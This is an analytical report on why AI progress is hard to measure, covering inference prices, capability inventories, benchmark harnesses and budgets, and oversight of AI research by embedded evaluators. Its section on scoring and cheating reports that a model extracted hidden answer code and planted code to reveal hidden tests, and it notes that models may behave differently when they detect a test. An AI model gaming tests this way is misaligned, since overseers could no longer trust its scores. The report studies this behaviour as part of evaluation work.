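*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how prices changed across the whole market, not only for the cheapest model at each capability level. It uses 21,024 list prices and estimates each model's capability from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7.

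| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at fixed performance | 9–900× |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed benchmark score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, best-value models | 5–10× |
| Zhu | List price per token at fixed capability, all models | 1.7× (1.1–2.4×) |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | 1.07× |

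The last row matters most for detecting better kernels or inference methods, because when a provider learns to run an existing model more cheaply, that model's price should fall. Zhu found that prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the overall decline came in steps, when new models entered the market. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contributed to a drop in February 2025, and small versions of GPT-5 to another in September. From January to July 2026, his main index did not fall at all.

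### Margins, hardware and longer answers

A provider's profit margin can hide a gain in efficiency. Suppose a provider spends $4 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $10. If better software cuts the cost to $2 and the price stays the same, the provider's margin rises from 60% to 80%, but customers see no change. If a rival later forces the price down to $5, outsiders see the price halve long after the software gain that made the cut possible. List prices also leave out private discounts, so large customers' prices may be falling faster than Zhu's figures suggest.

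To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models with open weights. Any company with enough chips can sell access to these, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They also removed the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year. Their estimates imply the following breakdown for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and for a set of competition mathematics problems:

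| Factor | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models ÷ open models) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Everything else | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The estimates for GPQA Diamond and mathematics agree on about 3× a year for "everything else", but both are imprecise, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9× respectively. The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When all open models were included instead of only the best-value ones, the estimate for GPQA Diamond was 0.85×, meaning that costs rose slightly after the hardware adjustment.

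The hardware adjustment is uncertain because a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well it runs a model. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with those sold up to mid-2026. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. An analyst who adjusted for arithmetic alone in such a year would wrongly attribute to software some of the gains from better memory and faster links.

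Gundlach and colleagues count better training data and distillation as part of the remaining 3×, so even that figure does not isolate gains from inference methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that distillation is the main cause, because small, cheap models improve as the largest models they learn from improve. A commenter objects that distillation should give a large gain only once. Byrnes replies that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so a smaller student can match last year's larger one. If he is right, prices mostly track progress in training, and outsiders can learn little from them about kernels or speculative decoding.

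The other complication is the number of tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes 20 times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analog circuits, the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But for individual questions that older models could already answer, the cost of a fully correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The median cost over all these questions still fell, from $0.052 to $0.039, because cheaper models had become able to answer them.

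Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but his data are too weak to show whether it fell. He had to apply token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to every earlier month. The counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch's study identified as the cheapest at their level, so they cannot test Roodman's result.

Customers also cannot tell from the bill how much computing a task required. On *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million tokens and cost $234.63 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5.2 used more than twice as many tokens and cost $105.08. Astra's average price per token was about five times as high, but a customer cannot tell from the price whether Astra is a larger model, OpenAI charges a higher margin, or Fable drew more of its tokens from a cheaper cache.

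### Why training compute predicts less than it did

Inference scaling lets one trained model perform at many different levels. On *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7 with 1/32 of the full limit for each attempt, at a cost of about $1.40, and 41.2 with the full limit, at a cost of $52.12. The training compute was the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew it exactly could not have said which score to expect.

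Today's models are much weaker when they can't write out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) tested leading models that had to answer immediately. They succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and this length has doubled about once a year. Redwood Research notes that when models can reason and use tools, the equivalent measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, doubles every few months. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much recent progress depends on compute that developers use after training.

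Some of that progress still originates in training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. It also agrees that once a model can solve a task by working for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. A modest amount of post-training can therefore enable gains that a developer then achieves by using more inference compute, and a record of training compute will include only the post-training.

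The share of measured progress that comes from this extra spending varies by test. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, the scores of the best-value models improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. They also found that the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year.

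Redwood Research instead argues that models cost more per task because they now complete longer tasks, and that at the length where they succeed half the time, they cost about 3% of what a person would. This is a good explanation for agents, but it cannot explain the rise on GPQA Diamond, where the questions have stayed the same. Either way, developers have room to spend more, because if an answer costs 3% of a human's fee, many customers would pay several times as much for a better one.

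More efficient inference also allows more inference scaling. The developer in the earlier example, whose chips now produce 3.9 times as many tokens, could serve more customers or use 3.9 times as many tokens on each question. The second option would make its model more capable without further training, additional chips or more electricity. Customers might notice better answers, but if the developer uses the model only for its own research, outsiders don't have even that clue.

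## Why is it hard to draw up an inventory of AI capabilities?

A government that cannot observe the inputs to AI progress could try to record the results instead. An inventory of AI capabilities would list what existing systems can do, how reliably they do it and who holds them. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators have each compiled parts of such a list, but nobody has a complete one.

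One entry in an inventory might state that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can settle some unsolved problems in mathematics, that OpenAI's customers can use it, and that it solves 2 of the 68 problems on a particular list with a budget of $300 per problem. The entry would be different with another list, a larger budget or a different way of checking the answers.

### Why a failed test proves little

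AI capabilities are harder to count than warheads, which are separate objects that stay the same whether or not anyone examines them. A model is a file that its owner can copy, and nothing in the file lists what the model can do. Developers train it on a huge range of material and find out afterwards what it has learned. OpenAI, for example, at first announced only that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that further tests settled the question, showing that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

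A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute that testers use to bring out its abilities. A success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

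A model can also fail by chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases, if its attempts are independent. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see no successes in about 300 attempts. Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the prompts, tools and budget used in those attempts.

### Choosing the tasks

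Evaluators start by choosing tasks to represent a capability, but there is no agreed set for one as broad as mathematical research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that the choice is highly subjective and that the list does not represent all of mathematics. The count also depends on a convention, since the 68 are conjectures drawn from 65 numbered problems, two of which supply more than one.

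Most evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which the tasks that AI systems reliably complete are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

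METR, which tests AI agents, has begun to add tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score is thus a lower bound on a model's ability at the kind of task tested, but it can still overstate how useful the model would be in an ordinary job.

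Benchmarks also become less useful, or saturate, once models get nearly full marks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI moved on to posing unsolved problems because its own mathematics benchmarks had saturated. Unsolved problems give a model plenty of room to improve, but the answers are hard to mark, and a problem's difficulty is unknown until someone solves it.

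### Eliciting the capability

Testers connect a model to its task through software called a harness, which passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. The choice of harness can affect a test's result more than anything else. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, published on the same day.

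With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
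|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. With the Standard harness, it changed the score by up to 45 percentage points, and more effort did not always raise the score. A tester who had tried only "none" and "low" would have concluded that reasoning made Astra worse. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

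Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same mistake. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. Puzzled by Sol's low scores, it had traced them to the same two features, preserved reasoning and compaction, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both turned on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

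ARC Prize now reports both figures because they have different uses. The Standard harness tests models from different companies under identical conditions, so its figure is better for measuring progress. A regulator who wants to know what people can do with Astra needs the higher figure. But an outside tester may not be able to obtain it, since even the developer can overlook two settings in its own product.

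### Setting the budget

A model usually solves more problems if it can work longer or try more often, so the evaluator has to set a limit. In FrontierMath Erdős, each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time. Epoch tested five models. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

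| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official test, numbers 74 and 126, every time. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so the limit alone would have excluded them. Astra might have found cheaper solutions under a lower limit, because the test software shows the model how much of its budget remains. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so Epoch paid about 11 times as much for two and a half times as many solved problems.

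Epoch keeps 3% as Astra's official score because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. That is sensible for comparing models, but an inventory of what Astra can do should include all five problems it solved. It might also have to include others, because Epoch tried most of the remaining 63 problems only two to five times, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem would fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time.

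Epoch AI does not consider its own efforts to draw out models' capabilities complete. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how Epoch tests models on a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, with four runs per problem and a limit of one million output tokens per run. When the collection launched in July 2026, Epoch had not yet tried the techniques behind the best-known AI discoveries in mathematics.

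### Scoring and cheating

FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. False successes should therefore be very rare, but a model that finds a proof and cannot translate it into Lean gets no credit. Translation can take a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

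Scoring is harder when a model can get the right output by the wrong means, as METR found when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* outlines the procedure. METR gives the model coding tasks of very different lengths and records how often it finishes each one. It then fits a curve of this form:

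**chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))**

Here σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to put benchmarks on one scale. When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

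| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The usual rule counts attempts in which a model cheated as failures, which is cautious because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes is too generous, because stealing an answer takes a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. The upper end of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

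METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat. If so, changing the prompt could move the result as much as changing the scoring rule. Models that detect a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

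### Stating the uncertainty

The error bars on time horizons have widened as the horizons have grown. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower. For Sol, the upper end was eight times the lower, even under the usual scoring rule.

One reason is that there are too few long tasks to test models on. Only five of the 228 tasks METR was then using took a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Changing the verdict on one of those five would change the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and it gave only a minimum of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

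On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some far longer than its earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Timing people on weeks-long tasks is slow and expensive, so an evaluator has to estimate how long some of the new tasks would take, and any error in those estimates carries over into the time horizon. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

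### Models that outsiders cannot test

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has access to the model, but companies often sell a restricted version and keep a stronger one for selected users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its public Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) says that only organisations Anthropic has verified, and some of its business customers, can use Mythos. An evaluator with an ordinary account might record that Fable refuses a dangerous request and miss that the underlying model can carry it out.

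Companies also have models that no customer can use. In the summer of 2026, about a month before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems, all from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers could not tell how reliably the model solved such problems.

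On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from another internal model, which a month earlier had produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This time OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive way of answering a question. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But some families contain only partial progress, so the rate for complete solutions is probably lower.

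Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the Erdős list, many of them in OpenAI's release. Two months earlier, the best score by any model Epoch could test was two. That score understated what AI could do in early September, because OpenAI was already running a considerably stronger model.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but the checking has still been difficult. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, and that only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. A Lean version may also prove something different from what the paper describes. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge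 and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution.

A correct proof doesn't show how the model arrived at it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its release of math results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't release the prompts or say how much compute it used for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. How much help the model had matters most for an inventory, because a model that solves a problem alone from one prompt has very different capabilities from one that needs a team of experts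 to guide it, even if the proofs are identical.

OpenAI has withheld some results entirely. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the 1,147-page proof remains private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct. Until it is published, nobody else can confirm the claim. If OpenAI had not announced the result, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect it existed.

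Leaving out internal models can also distort estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In November, METR published a partly redacted study of AI research inside Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi comments in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, an argument that no longer works once internal models are included.

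### How useful is a partial inventory?

An incomplete list can still be enough for many decisions, because they often require only a lower bound on what a model can do. Once tests show that a model can break into well-protected systems, its developer and a regulator have reason to restrict access, whatever else the model can do. A partial list is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. If two states agreed not to build models above some level of ability, a list of tests that the other's models had failed would give each state little assurance, particularly if the other state chose which models to submit.

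An incomplete inventory can also show trends if evaluators keep their methods the same. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness understates what it can do, but can be fairly compared with Sol's 7.8%. METR's individual measurements are imprecise, but a long series can reveal growth too large to be explained by measurement error.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, focus on dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. They can draw on secret expertise that private evaluators lack, and developers often let them test models before release. This access is largely voluntary, apart from what reporting laws require. The institutes also have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, so the public sees only part of what they learn.

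Independent evaluators publish more of their methods. Epoch has released its test software and the problem statements for FrontierMath Erdős, so anyone with the money can repeat the test on a public model. ARC Prize also publishes its testing software. These tests cover abstract games and one part of mathematics, and their results for public models do not apply to the models a company runs internally.

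METR tested Sol with more access than a customer has. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual safeguards, access to its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

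Developers know the most about their own models and publish some of what they know in system cards, which accompany a release and describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's cards assign risk levels. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A risk level shows that a model has passed a threshold but not by how much, and each company sets its own thresholds, so one developer's "High" may differ from another's. The company also chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model in them, and usually publishes a card only when it releases the model.

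## Can AI research be monitored directly?

Outsiders who cannot see software gains may still be able to monitor the experiments, researchers and, increasingly, AI agents that produce them. An evaluator based in a developer's offices can learn a lot this way. Secret projects are much harder to find, because many useful experiments need only a few chips, and AI agents reduce the number of people who know about the work.

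### How much compute does a new idea need?

If every new idea took a large cluster to develop, monitors could find AI research by counting chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this premise by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they were based on. Barnett chose innovations that the developers had adopted, whether or not other researchers cited them often.

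For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including models that served only for comparison. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. The table gives five examples, with that speed expressed as the equivalent number of H100s.

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
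| ZeRO (divides a model's memory needs among chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention (reduces the memory that attention needs) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. Some, such as ZeRO, still need many chips for a short time.

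Barnett then estimated that either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform 10²¹ FLOP in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

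The finding depends heavily on older innovations. All eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's data took more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². Excluding innovations that used almost no compute, he found that the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress.

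The eight-H100 result is also less certain than the GPT-2 one. Barnett found no hardware figures for 13 of the innovations, including six of the seven that used more than 10²³ FLOP, so the true share that needed only a few chips may be smaller.

Other gaps in the data could shift the results in either direction. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so researchers used more compute than Barnett could count. But they had plenty of chips and little reason to conserve compute. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller tests and look for ideas that need less compute. The study also leaves out closed models and post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

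### Testing ideas at scale

Barnett mostly counted the compute behind the first paper on each idea, but a developer needs more compute than that before it can rely on the idea in a large model. Scher cites AI engineers who report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations help more at large scale, which is further evidence that small experiments are not enough. A secret project might therefore invent methods on a few hidden chips but need a large, visible cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Nobody outside the companies knows how severely a shortage of compute would limit frontier research.

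MIRI has designed a rule around this need for large clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, for which the developer would hand over its training code. Inspectors, probably using software, would check that the code contained only techniques from an approved list. The list would initially include all major known methods, so an unlisted method would be evidence of forbidden research.

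The draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Running all year at 40% utilisation, they could perform:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is more than the total for any of Barnett's 36 innovations except one, although a few of the others need hundreds of chips at once. The same 16 chips would take five years to complete one run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would do little to stop people from developing new methods, but it would make those methods hard to use in a large model without a bigger hidden cluster.

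A list of approved code would also miss improvements in training data, which may account for much of the progress in software. Scher suggests limiting the amount of machine-written text or the subjects the data may cover, but admits that forbidden improvements would be hard to define and detect. Inspectors would also need checks on the chips to confirm that the developer had run the code it submitted.

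More basically, MIRI has no settled definition of the research it wants to restrict. Broadly, MIRI means work that makes AI systems more capable or more efficient, or that undermines verification, such as better ways of training a model across many small sites. But the draft would let companies keep selling access to existing models. An engineer who made such a model cheaper to run would be improving a permitted product, and might also be making forbidden training more efficient. Inspectors would need a more precise rule to judge such cases consistently.

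### Watching the researchers

Few people have the skills to advance the frontier. MIRI roughly estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. The count depends heavily on who is included. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Overall, MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research.

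One MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 AI researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. If efficiency now triples every year, it would still grow about 1.4× a year at that slower rate, or sixfold in five years. Inspectors would have to watch far more than 500 people to stop progress altogether.

Inspectors could start by talking to researchers. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, much sooner than most technical methods. They recommend holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing participants' safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also have governments track where researchers from restricted fields work. If several leading specialists left their jobs and took no visible new ones,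 investigators would have a reason to look further.

Whistleblowers can reveal projects that inspectors do not know about. Scher's model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. For researchers in authoritarian states, asylum for their whole family might matter more than money. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects.

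These methods are better at detecting violations than at proving compliance. If a thousand interviews produce no confession, there may be no secret project, or the people in it may have lied or never been on the interview list. Lie detectors would not resolve this uncertainty, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher also considers signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, but judges that these would not stop a highly competent violator.

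### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Auditors could work full-time at organisations that have the staff and chips to do restricted research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations. Under MIRI's proposal, a company such as OpenAI would stop developing new models and sell products based on existing ones, while American and Chinese auditors checked that it complied. Their job would be harder in one respect than a nuclear inspector's, because they might have to read the code to tell a forbidden experiment from ordinary engineering.

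Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar for companies that are still developing new models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly. As a first step, he wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same level of access.

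Both companies have since given evaluators access, on different terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a short pilot that OpenAI had already run over the summer. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* sets out the terms at Anthropic, and the blogger thezvi covers OpenAI's agreements of 16 November in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

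| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher each, escorted, using OpenAI's devices | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six researchers with employee-level access | Anthropic can ask to remove certain categories of information but cannot block publication; METR can publicly dispute the removals |
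| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with access that depends on the assessment | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for instance, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

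METR's terms at Anthropic are much stronger, but they would still keep many software gains from the public. Anthropic can ask METR to remove details of model architecture, and some of those gains come from changes to architecture. METR's researchers might therefore know why a new model is more efficient but be unable to publish the reason. One reason companies want such limits is that they worry evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

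Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, but Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

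### When agents do the research

Interviews, employment records and whistleblower rewards depend on people who know about the work. A secret project that used agents for most of its research would employ fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is six times MIRI's estimate of the leading companies' combined technical staff, although one agent's work is not equivalent to one researcher's.

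Agents are also easy to copy, and they run on relatively few chips. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do most of the research. Monitors could then learn little about the pace of progress by counting researchers.

Automation makes declared developers easier to monitor. Agents leave extensive logs, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and a developer can monitor all their actions continuously, which few people would accept for human staff. Scher suggests that software could search the prompts and outputs on monitored chips for restricted research. But users might disguise their work, and inspectors could not see the logs of a project on hidden chips.

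An agreement could also try to stop developers from building models that can do this research. Scher's examples include limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. But a low score would not prove that the model could not do the research.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

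Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and found that the share of work that Claude did at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

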